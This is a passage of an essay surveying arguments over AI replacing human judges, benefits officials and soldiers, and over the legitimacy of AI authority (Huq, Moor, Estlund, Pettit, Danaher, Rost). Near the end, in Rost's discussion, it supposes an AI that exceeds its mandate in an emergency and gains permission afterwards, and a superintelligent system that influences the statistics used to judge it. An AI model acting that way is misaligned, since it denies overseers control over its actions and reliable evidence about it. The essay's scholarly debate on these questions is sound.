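Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls judging "an inherently human business" in a *Daily Telegraph* article reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). He is content for judges to use AI to manage large volumes of material, as in complicated fraud trials, provided they check its output for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy. But he objects to AI taking over the judging itself, arguing that judges need to be able to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies" and that they rely on impressions and on moral and emotional responses as well as logic. He also expects people to accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine.

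Sumption has been a judge, and he is probably right that judges do not decide by logic alone. But his reasons are too weak to show that AI should *never* replace judges. If empathy matters because it helps judges reach better decisions, Volokh's blind panel could in principle detect its absence, and a machine that did as well without it would have met the objection. His point about acceptance is a prediction about the public, which experimenters have begun to test, and public attitudes may change as people get used to machines. His conclusion needs something like Susienka's second step, which holds that a person is owed the judge's attention whether or not it improves the result.

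### What happens to the people who stop deciding

Susienka also argues that people who hand over hard decisions harm themselves. People keep their moral capacities by using them. A judge who has to sentence a particular person must consider whether the punishment is proportionate, and a society whose members make such decisions keeps asking whether its laws are good. If machines make these decisions instead, people lose that practice. They also lose what the philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility", the sense that the way their society is run is partly up to them, which Susienka regards as part of living with dignity.

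Weizenbaum thought something similar happened to surgeons. They need some detachment to cut into living flesh, but he thought that after many years many came to see their patients as mere objects, and eventually to see everyone that way, including themselves.

Most of this is a claim about psychology, which Susienka supports with analogy and plausible conjecture, not measurements. It also applies to fewer people than it first appears to, because most citizens never decide anyone's benefit claim or sentence anyone. Giving those jobs to a machine would deprive officials of practice and leave everybody else much as they were, with jurors the main exception. The argument seems stronger for questions that citizens now settle among themselves, such as what their laws should be. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and thinks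 this is a reason to ask how people came to trust one another so little.

Susienka concludes from the harm to both sides that there should be a *right to a human decision* in at least some high-stakes cases. Under such a right, a human must make certain decisions about a person, or at least be able to review them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against this right. Susienka leaves the exact list of decisions to public debate but expects it to cover those that affect people's liberty, health and relationships.

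### Machines that decide to kill

If any decisions belong only to humans, the decision to kill someone should be one of them. Lethal autonomous weapons find and kill people without a human operator intervening. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) contrasts them with ordinary drones, which people fly by remote control. An autonomous weapon instead searches for whatever matches a target profile and can, in theory, decide to attack by itself.

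The Catholic Church has consistently opposed such weapons. Pope Francis said in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." In May 2026 his successor, Leo XIV, presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, the encyclical followed more than a decade of meetings between the Church and leaders of the AI industry. In a passage quoted by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, Leo argues that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

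Leo's reasoning is close to Susienka's and needs no religious premise. His conclusion is stricter, since Susienka would weigh the loss against other things and Leo forbids the practice outright. His rule also applies well beyond weapons. A death sentence is irreversible, and so, in a sense, are the years someone spends in prison before a successful appeal, or the months Bauserman went without his refund. Depending on how broadly it is read, Leo's rule would exclude machines from little more than killing or from a large part of public administration.

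Both popes have also argued that handing lethal decisions to algorithms protects politicians and military leaders from feeling the moral weight of what they do, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). Leo wants responsibility defined at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it. Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups called for action against "killer robots" in a joint statement in 2023. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch helped to found, wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. At least one AI company has objected as well. In May 2026, Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* reported a legal dispute between the US military and Anthropic, which had objected to the use of its AI for mass surveillance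 and autonomous killing.

War is both the most compelling and the hardest case for this view. Susienka distinguishes war from courts and hospitals because soldiers often have to act fast under great emotional strain and have no relationship of care with the people they fight. A defendant can expect the judge's full attention, but nobody considers an enemy soldier under artillery fire as an individual, and most people don't think this alone makes artillery immoral. So if autonomous weapons are wrong, the reason can't simply be that they kill people whom nobody has considered individually.

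Suppose an autonomous weapon mistook civilians for fighters half as often as soldiers do. Of every hundred civilians whom soldiers would have killed by mistake, fifty would live. Someone who rejects the weapon for the sake of human dignity has to explain to those fifty why the way people are killed matters more than their survival. Opponents have two good replies. Nobody could establish the error rate without fighting a war, which is Thompson's problem with testing, and leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers and feel less responsible may start more wars. But both replies are about consequences, so they would weaken if the facts turned out differently. The remaining option is to hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, as many people believe about torture. Leo appears to take that position, which is coherent but gives people who don't already share it little reason to adopt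 it.

### Three objections

The most obvious objection is that human benefits officials often fail to give people the attention the argument demands. Michigan's staff had Bauserman's protest for months before anyone reviewed what he had sent. Weizenbaum himself said that surgeons and other professionals come to treat people as objects. If a hurried official stamps a form without reading it, the claimant gets no more recognition than he would from a machine, and may get a worse decision.

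Susienka could answer that the hurried official has failed in a duty, whereas a machine cannot have one. The claimant can demand better from a person, and the person can be ashamed. This has some force, but a duty that officials routinely neglect does little for the people they owe it to. The ideal survives the objection but costs more to meet. A right to a human decision would have to include enough time for the official to think about the case, and it would give claimants very little unless the government paid for that time.

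A second objection is that a fairer decision may be the more respectful one. A judge who gives longer sentences to defendants of one race may look such a defendant in the eye and agonise over the case, but has not treated them as an equal. Susienka replies that a machine that treated everyone alike would still not recognise anyone. Susienka also doubts that a machine would treat everyone alike, because people choose its data and its aims. For example, a bank that mainly wants to avoid bad loans may set its system to turn away many reliable borrowers.

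Both points are reasonable, but neither settles which loss is worse. If the machine really were fairer, the defendant would lose recognition from a biased judge but gain several years of freedom, and it is hard to see how respect for the defendant could require the judge. Susienka comes close to accepting this, granting that people who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and not saying that anyone should stop them. Susienka also grants that delegation may sometimes be the best option overall. These concessions make the right to a human decision one that its holder can waive, and the moral loss one consideration among several. However, a defendant could not waive the other harm, the public's loss of practice in judging, on the public's behalf.

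The third objection is that the argument may not hold for future AI systems, because its central premise is that they are not moral agents of the right kind. Susienka grants that many AI systems have rudimentary agency, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but sees no reason to presume that they will become capable of self-reflection or recognition. If they did, they might be able to bear the weight of a decision, and the third step of the argument from recognition would fail. Susienka adds that people might still be wrong to pass their responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations they have to one another. Weizenbaum's version of the argument would also survive. He was willing to regard a sufficiently advanced computer as a kind of animal, but insisted that some problems confront only human beings. A machine with a conscience would still not have grown up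 as a child or have a body that could go to prison.

It would also be difficult to know when the date had arrived. Susienka points out that people already form attachments to chatbots and may come to believe, wrongly, that a system recognises them. Developers can train a model to produce the behaviour that would persuade most people. A machine that really was a moral agent might also have rights, and people would have to ask whether they were entitled to make it spend its existence judging them. Moor deliberately put this question aside when he limited his argument to computers that are not persons.

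## The view that the better decision-maker should decide

If a machine would decide unemployment claims more accurately than adjudicators do, keeping the adjudicators means that more claimants get the wrong decision. On the instrumental view, that is reason enough to let the machine decide. The view favours whichever decides better, so an agency that follows it should switch back if adjudicators start to outperform the machine.

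### Moor's maxims

Moor reached this view by testing three rules for limiting computers and finding a counterexample to each. One rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. Moor saw its appeal, since a computer could competently decide which shoe someone should put on first in the morning and still make that person's life worse. But people may also want to make medical decisions that a computer would make far better. Moor thought there would be a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide if doing so saved many lives.

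Another rule would bar computers from making decisions that humans make more competently. Moor replied that some factory work and long space voyages are so boring or dangerous that sparing people from them would be worth somewhat worse decisions. Avoiding long delays could also justify somewhat worse decisions in a benefits office. A claimant who can't pay the rent may prefer a program that is right 94% of the time and gives an answer today to an official who is right 96% of the time and takes four months.

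The rule Moor found most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions humans can't override. He challenged it by imagining computers that drive cars much more safely than people do, but with an accident rate that soars when passengers take over. It would then be better to lock the controls. This is a persuasive reason to stop passengers from overriding the cars, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to, because a city could deny passengers a steering wheel and still keep the power to take the cars off the road.

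Moor's own position requires somebody to have that power. He held that people who delegate decisions to a computer must keep asking how good it is, what evidence shows this, and why it is better than a person in that role. He feared that economic pressure would stop them asking. He also warned that "the computer says so" can hide who decided what. A company might announce that its computer has decided to lay off 20% of the staff when it has only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

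Moor's one absolute prohibition was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which take priority. He had in mind goals such as promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. The prohibition follows from the instrumental view that a decision-maker should be judged by how well it serves people's goals. If a computer also chose the goals, there would be nothing else to judge it by. It could promote the welfare of computers at the expense of humans and still meet the goals it had chosen. Moor thought the prohibition would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

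In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) argues that nobody can keep value choices away from computers in this way, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. In related work, Johnson and Verdicchio define values as the things people consider important. They look for values in the whole arrangement of people and technology, and reject the idea that engineers can add values to a program as a component.

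Moor's prohibition covers priorities among values, so on a strict reading it excludes far more than he expected. For example, whoever sets the threshold at which a fraud detector stops a payment has set a priority between protecting public money and protecting honest claimants from hardship. If the program learns its threshold from past cases, the priority comes from those cases, and perhaps nobody ever stated it.

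He could answer that officials should set the threshold and leave the rest to the program. That works for a risk score, but less well for a language model that reads two accounts of a resignation. How far an unsafe night shift excuses walking out is partly a question of values, and it comes up in a slightly different form in every file.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq asks whether people should have a legal right to a human decision when the state gives them a benefit or coerces them. Moor wrote about computers in general, but Huq is mostly concerned with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to classify new ones.

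Huq takes a right to a human decision to mean that a human considers the case after the machine has classified the person. He needs this narrower definition because people choose a program's data and aims and keep it running, so in one sense every machine decision already involves humans. He examines four possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all.

*Accuracy.* Huq argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than humans on tasks both can do, so accuracy is often no reason to want a human. He adds that American law doesn't guarantee each person a correct decision, only a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level. He takes seriously errors that fall mainly on one race or sex, but regards them as a problem of equality that going back to more error-prone humans would not solve.

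Some people think it matters that a person can take part in a decision about her and give her reasons, even when this changes nothing. Huq doubts that a right to a human decision can rest on this, partly because he doubts that humans are better for a claimant's dignity. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may examine a claimant's failings, rank her in a few minutes and perhaps take a dislike to her, all of which a machine would spare her. He also argues that the hope of mercy cannot support a right, since nobody is entitled to mercy. He suspects that the remaining case for a human decision is "little more than an aesthetic preference".

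This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human contact is respectful, but not to Susienka, whose claim is about how officials ought to behave.

Being heard can also change the result. Huq takes up the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious person looked into it and found the error. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should get such a person, but Huq gives several reasons for doubt:

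- Human reviewers introduce errors as well as removing them.
- The people who appeal may be those with money, education or confidence, and not those with the best cases. Huq calls the undeserving ones "Elizabeth Taylors", and points out that a benefit they win may be lost to someone who needs it.
- The law often fixes in advance which facts count, so a claimant's new facts may be irrelevant.
- If a program lacks important information, improving its data helps everyone, whereas an appeal helps one person and may delay the wider repair.

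Huq's main evidence on reviewers comes from criminal justice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Crystal Yang, whom Huq cites, found that differences between judges then doubled, racial disparities grew, and a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive an extra six months. Guay and Parent found that when probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool, the overall predictions became less accurate.

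These are good reasons not to let officials adjust risk scores on a hunch, but Taylor's problem was false information, which a person can check against documents. An official who is bad at predicting who will reoffend may still be good at noticing that a record is wrong. Huq prefers to audit the whole system, which may well help more people. But an audit would not have got Taylor her housing assistance that month, and an agency can both run audits and correct individual mistakes.

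*The quality of the state's reasoning.* On this justification, the state owes people reasons and should treat them as individuals, whether or not this changes the result. Huq answers that the state often gives no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that a program rests on reasons that its designers supplied. As for individual treatment, human judgement relies on generalisations too.

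He makes a partial exception for decisions about what someone has already done. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, out of the room, guesses that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour. If the state punished people on evidence like the owner's, they would have less reason to obey the law, because the evidence against them would be the same whether or not they broke it.

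Huq thinks this gives the individual no complaint, because the interest in deterrence is the state's. That seems to overlook that an innocent person punished on such evidence could object that their innocence made no difference to the outcome. Huq can still say that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions, but a finding of fraud, like the one against Bauserman, concerns the past.

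*Effects on society.* Machine decisions make it cheaper for the state to use its powers, so it may use them more. Staff may trust the machines too much. Power may shift further towards organisations that hold a lot of data, and the law may develop more slowly if no human is there to reinterpret it. Huq sympathises with these worries but thinks an individual right to a human reviewer is the wrong remedy, because scattered claimants are unlikely to correct an imbalance of power. He would use regular audits to counter staff complacency, and suggests breaking up concentrations of power directly.

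### What Huq would put in its place

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which requires more than statistical calibration. The program must not rely on flawed data, must meet normal industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He says many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed, so a good deal of existing practice would have violated the right.

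Huq also argues that machines should not make some decisions at all. These include decisions where there is too little past data or nothing suitable to predict. Critics of software that rates teachers, for example, say that no good measure of a teacher's contribution exists. He also excludes decisions that depend on questions of cause and effect that a machine can't answer. In one study of hip replacements, machine learning could identify which patients would live long enough to benefit, but not how much the operation would improve each patient's life. Finally, he excludes decisions with an ethical component, which include much of what civil and criminal courts do.

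These exclusions depend on what the technology can do, so they may not last. Huq wrote before language models could draft a ruling, and could still say that nobody was suggesting machine learning could answer ethical questions. If a model could argue about such questions as well as judges do, most of his argument would support using it. Moor's prohibition would still stand, because it doesn't depend on computers being bad at choosing values.

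Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes Huq's proposal further in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether from humans or machines, and expects that some may eventually claim a right to a *machine* decision. He thinks that if machines do better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse decision.

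### Inconsistency and delay

The instrumental view is considerably stronger when machines are compared with actual officials rather than ideal ones. Chen and Eagel, whom Huq also cites, found that factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of the outcomes in asylum decisions. An applicant who might be sent back to danger has good reason to want the decision to depend less on other factors. A program can at least give the same answer whenever it receives the same facts.

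Consistent decisions can still be wrong, however. A program that refused every asylum application would be consistent, but it would turn away people who qualify. When two judges give similar offenders very different sentences, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, but a binding guideline could lead both to make the same mistake. Huq accepts that differences in sentencing alone don't prove a system is faulty, because deciding which differences are unjustified requires some idea of what punishment is for.

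Slow decisions are another reason to consider automation. Coglianese notes that some administrative bodies leave people waiting years for a decision, and he thinks much of the public might prefer an automated system. He cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. An asylum claim has much higher stakes than a disagreement over a parcel, and eBay's customers can shop elsewhere. Still, even a correct decision to grant a benefit comes too late if the claimant has already lost her home. An agency could also reduce delay by hiring more officials, so delay supports delegating decisions to AI only if the government can't find them or won't pay for them.

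### Ten thousand claims

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and the law entitles 8,000 of them to it. Officials wrongly refuse 10% of the entitled claimants and wrongly pay 15% of the others, while a machine wrongly refuses 6% and wrongly pays 10%. The machine would refuse 480 entitled people instead of 800 and pay 200 people by mistake instead of 300. Anyone who wants to keep human officials should be able to justify that choice to the 320 additional entitled people the officials would refuse.

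Now suppose that 800 of the 8,000 entitled claimants are recent migrants, whose work records the machine reads badly. The officials wrongly refuse 10% of migrants and non-migrants alike. The machine still wrongly refuses 480 people, but 240 of them are migrants. Using the machine therefore raises a migrant's risk of wrongful refusal from 10% to 30% and lowers everyone else's to about 3%.

The machine wrongly refuses migrants three times as often as the officials do, although its overall error rate hasn't changed. If every wrongful refusal counts equally, the machine is still better, because it wrongly refuses 160 more migrants but 480 fewer other people. The officials are better only if wrongly refusing a migrant is more than three times as bad as wrongly refusing someone else, or if it is wrong to harm one group to benefit another. The agency could also leave migrants' claims to the officials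 and give the machine the rest, if it had noticed the pattern and could lawfully sort people this way. That would cut wrongful refusals to 320, fewer than either the officials or the machine would make alone.

Appeals can also reverse the result. With the original figures, suppose half of the people whom officials wrongly refuse win on appeal, because the refusal letter gives them a reason they can answer. The machine's letters give no such reason, so only a tenth of the people it wrongly refuses win. As Huq warns, some people with no entitlement will also win, say 10% of those the officials rightly refuse and 2% of those the machine rightly refuses.

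| Invented figures for 10,000 claims | Officials | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people refused at first | 800 | 480 |
| Entitled people still refused after appeals | 400 | 432 |
| Other people paid by mistake at first | 300 | 200 |
| Other people paid by mistake after appeals | 470 | 236 |

The machine began 320 people ahead but now leaves 32 more entitled people without their money than the officials do. It still makes fewer mistakes in total, 668 against 870, because it pays far fewer people by mistake. An agency should choose the machine if it thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, but keep the officials if it thinks a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad.

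A supporter of the machine would sensibly reply that the agency should improve the letters. If more than one in six of the people the machine wrongly refused won on appeal, it would again leave fewer people wrongly refused. But then the case for the machine depends partly on the individual appeals that Huq mistrusts.

### What counts as better

Error rates cannot establish whether a wrongful refusal is five or ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. The instrumental view depends on people already agreeing on this, as well as on which decisions are correct, what distribution of errors across groups is acceptable, and how much a month's wait matters. Without that agreement, two people can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which decision-maker is better.

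People can disagree about which decision-maker is better even when the decisions can be checked. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, it went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Digging up a pipe shows whether it is defective, so by this measure the city chose the worse decision-maker. But the hit rate covers only the places where somebody digs, and a resident whose house the tool ranked low might have cared more about being certain that her own water was safe than about efficient digging.

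When a decision can't be checked directly against the facts, expert opinion can sometimes stand in for the right answer. Moor described MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. They disagreed with each other about some treatments, but they agreed that the patient should recover. Judges who disagree about a sentence may not even share a goal, since one may want to deter other offenders and another may want to give this one a second chance.

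Supporters of this view can count almost anything as part of what makes a decision better. Huq's version includes due process, privacy and equality, and someone could add whether claimants feel they had a hearing. This protects the view from many objections, but each addition is another value to weigh against the others. Moor insisted that humans should do the weighing but did not say which humans, and a labour department, a software supplier and a claimant would probably weigh the values differently.

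## The view that authority must come from the governed

Somebody has to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. On one view, that choice belongs to the people who have to live under the decision, and nobody gains a right to decide for them just by being wiser. The opposing view, which is very old, is that whoever knows best should decide.

The dispute is about legitimacy in the sense of a right to decide. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Stone and Mittelstadt complain that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, deliberately uses the word to mean the public's belief that power is rightful. That belief can differ from the right itself, since people may accept a system that has no right to rule them or resent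 one that does.

### The case for rule by the wiser

Plato wanted guardians to govern the state, people with exceptional knowledge and a firm commitment to the common good. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, makes their case persuasively before rejecting it. The would-be guardians promise to count everybody's interests equally, and claim only to know better how to achieve what is good for everybody. They argue that most adults regret some of their own decisions, and that government should be no different from other areas where people let someone else decide, as when they trust doctors with their health, pilots with their lives, and parents with decisions about their children.

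*Epistocracy* is the modern word for rule by those who know best. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues for a form of it that bars uninformed and irrational people from voting. He considers this at least less unjust than universal suffrage, according to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*.

An AI that outperformed every human official would strengthen the argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Dahl doubted that any group had expert answers to questions such as how to look after the poor or how much to spend on defence. He also expected guardians to become despots within a few years or generations, as they promoted their relatives and enriched themselves. An AI has no relatives to promote and need not want money, though the company that owns it may. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes the objection that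 epistocracy would have bad consequences from the objection that it is wrong whatever its consequences. Dahl's concerns about ignorance and corruption are of the first kind, so a good enough AI could answer them.

Dahl's other replies don't depend on the guardians being human. A patient can follow a doctor's advice without giving the doctor the power to order the operation, and Dahl wanted governments to treat experts the same way, "on tap, not on top". Choosing a bad accountant mainly affects the client, whereas the state enforces its decisions on everyone, if necessary with prison. Finally, most policies sacrifice one good thing for another. Preserving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and science can't settle whether the wilderness is worth the lost jobs.

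The point about sacrifices is open to doubt because a machine might also reason better than people about ethics. If it did, Dahl would still want people to keep final control, but he would need to justify leaving it with those who would use it worse.

### What makes the expert the boss

The philosopher David Estlund debated the economist Bryan Caplan, who had more faith in rule by economists. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts that some people may know better what the law should be, but asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that if being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians makes the same point with the example of a dietitian who knows better than her relatives what they should eat.

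Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to it. He excludes views that are crazy or vicious, but not views that are merely mistaken. Educated voters might share some bias that nobody has yet thought to check for, and a citizen could reasonably suspect this even if the suspicion is wrong. It is easy to have similar suspicions about an AI, because a company chose its training data and decided which answers to reward, and a sensible person could doubt that the company did so impartially.

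Caplan replies in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that economists who block a tariff stop the majority from doing this to consumers. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that "because I know best" seems a better reason to obey than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government.

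This is a serious problem for Estlund, since some reasonable people also object to majority rule. His best answer is that a voter who loses today may win next time, whereas epistocracy makes some people "formally and permanently" subject to others (quoted in Landa and Pevnick 2019). Landa and Pevnick object that this contrast works less well for representative government, in which a few people make the laws, than for direct democracy. Still, voters can dismiss their representatives and stand for election themselves, whereas no person could stand for a role that only a superintelligence can fill.

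Brennan accepts that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to rule, but he argues that ignorance can disqualify people from exercising power over others. Even if he is right, showing that the present adjudicators are unfit doesn't give a machine the right to replace them.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects epistocracy without relying on what reasonable people could accept. He argues that the best reason to obey an expert is that the expert makes up for one's own unreliability. Obedience helps only if people can identify the expert, and what the expert requires, more reliably than they could settle the matter themselves. In politics, people with different outlooks will identify different experts, so no expert gains authority over everybody. An AI that checks earnings records could pass this test more easily than any human expert, because anyone can count its mistakes. It could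 not pass if its task were to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is, since people who disagree about that will also disagree about which AI is wise.

### What the main theories would ask of an AI

Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority is the easiest account of legitimate authority for a machine to satisfy. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. *The Service Conception* calls this condition the normal justification thesis. A small employer, for instance, already has a duty to withhold the right amount of tax. If a program calculates the amount more reliably than the employer does, the employer has reason to follow its directives, even without understanding how it works.

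The employer does need some way to know that the program is reliable, a requirement that Placani examines and criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A track record is enough for tax tables. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that it would be enough for a superintelligent AI running part of a government. Such a system would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* objects more generally that Raz's test misses what makes democratic authority legitimate. The test also fits some decisions poorly. The warehouse worker wants to know what the state owes her, and helping her act better on her own reasons won't answer that.

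John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who use it must be able to justify it with reasons citizens can follow. According to Rost, an AI could fail this test in two ways. Its reasoning may be opaque, because people lack access to it or the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, because no human mind could follow it even with full access. COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, was opaque because its maker claimed its workings were a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, with warnings about its limits, but could not let it determine the sentence.

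A decision needs more than good reasons, because they don't show that the right body made it in the right way, as Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out. Suppose the worker received a letter correctly explaining why the law denied her the benefit, but the sender was a software company that nobody had appointed. She could ignore the letter even though its explanation was correct.

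Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, the principle that institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. In the earlier example of a machine that read migrants' work records badly, each migrant saw only one refusal letter. Christiano's principle seems to require the agency to publish error rates for each group and let migrants challenge them. Even a machine that treated everyone equally would fall short if the people it judged could not find that out.

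Philip Pettit's theory is the hardest for a powerful AI to satisfy. He understands freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in one's life, even if they never use it. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes but can pull the reins at any time. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, concludes that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree, like pets with kind owners. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can contest its use and, in the last resort, remove whoever holds it. Sparrow thinks the machine would have to be unable to harm anyone, and that a guarantee it would never want to is not enough.

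Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument applies to God, whom people cannot outvote or overthrow. Anyone who hopes that God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that Pettit wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he described. The comparison shows that many people would accept some domination by a being they believed to be perfectly good. It is less reassuring about actual machines, because believers hold that God is good by nature, whereas people need to check a company's assurance about its product.

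Non-domination matters even for AI systems far less capable than superintelligence. Michigan's MiDAS was unsophisticated, but it made it easy for the state's unemployment agency to use its power over Grant Bauserman, and his right to protest did not check that power in time.

### Danaher's worry about rule by algorithm

People could also lose control of government without handing it to a superintelligence. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes a system in which algorithms organise public decisions so thoroughly that people can no longer take a real part in them or understand them. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces participation and comprehension, both of which legitimate procedures must allow.

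Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software puts each item wherever it fits, which saves space and speeds up orders, but workers can't find anything unless the software plots a route to it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements will make governments dependent on software in the same way.

He thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. A taxpayer who knows that a program looks for tax evaders should also be able to examine the factors it uses. Programmers may understand the program better than taxpayers do, but relying on them would replace rule by algorithm with rule by programmers, and some systems are too complex even for programmers to understand.

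Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on outcomes as well as procedures, so a loss of comprehension has to be weighed against the benefits of these systems. He does not conclude that governments should dismantle them. Revenue agencies are short of staff, and catching tax evaders with algorithms helps to pay for public services. Well-designed programs might also be less biased than officials.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. A program may owe nobody an explanation, but a tax agency that uses it owes the public one. Danaher's comprehension requirement still needs softening, because few taxpayers understand the existing tax code. They can, however, ask an accountant,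 a journalist or an opposition politician who does.

Even that chance could disappear if AI systems both wrote and applied the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) accepts that they might make law more consistent, but says they could also change it faster than people can learn it, or interpret it in language people can't decipher. It argues that rules that are neither general nor public are an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law.

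### Rost's six tests

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combines these demands into a single examination of six tests, all of which an AI must pass. He applies it to an imaginary AI that is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits the AI's powers, humans can override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

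| Test | What it asks | Rost's view of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does its ability give it a defensible right to decide? | Needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Institutions may be able to fix it |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Institutions may be able to fix it |
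| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Rost suggests familiar safeguards. Several AI systems could check each other so that one failure would not be catastrophic, and an independent body could enforce the limits of the mandate. He expects constant pressure on those limits, because a legislature that sees the AI handle treaties well may reasonably give it authority over trade, and then migration. Each step would have democratic approval, but the legislature would end up with little left to do. In an emergency, the AI might also exceed its mandate, succeed, and receive permission afterwards.

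Rost thinks better institutions won't help with legitimacy or non-domination. Rawls assumed that citizens could follow the reasons their rulers gave, and Pettit assumed that they could tell when to object. Rost argues that both theories rely on *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Safeguards normally back each other up. For example, a central bank that explains itself badly still has to face a parliamentary committee that understands inflation. But if an AI's mind is too different for any committee to understand, then explanation, questioning and sanctions all become unreliable at once.

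Rost is right that these safeguards have a common foundation, but his premise is stronger than he needs. People can often check work they could never have produced. A chess player can play through a winning combination and see that it wins, even if they would never have found it. Popular control requires that somebody independent can check the decisions that matter, which may remain possible even when the gap in ability is very large.

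Rost also expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from mental operations humans can't perform. But a machine could outperform a ministry by reading every file, never getting tired and making fewer mistakes, and each of its decisions might still be easy to explain. He concedes that if the problem turns out to be opacity, the failure of public reason becomes a technical one. His argument is strongest for large decisions about values, where there is no winning position to reach and people can't check the answer without repeating the reasoning.

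Rost considers whether he has rigged the result by applying democratic theories to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get varied results on his tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed. Since he admits that no existing institution perfectly satisfies all six tests, they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for deciding what to prohibit.

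### Central banks and courts

Democracies already give binding powers to unelected officials. Central bankers set interest rates that can cause people to lose their homes, and few voters could explain how they choose those rates. If this is legitimate, authority from the governed can't require voters to approve or even understand every decision.

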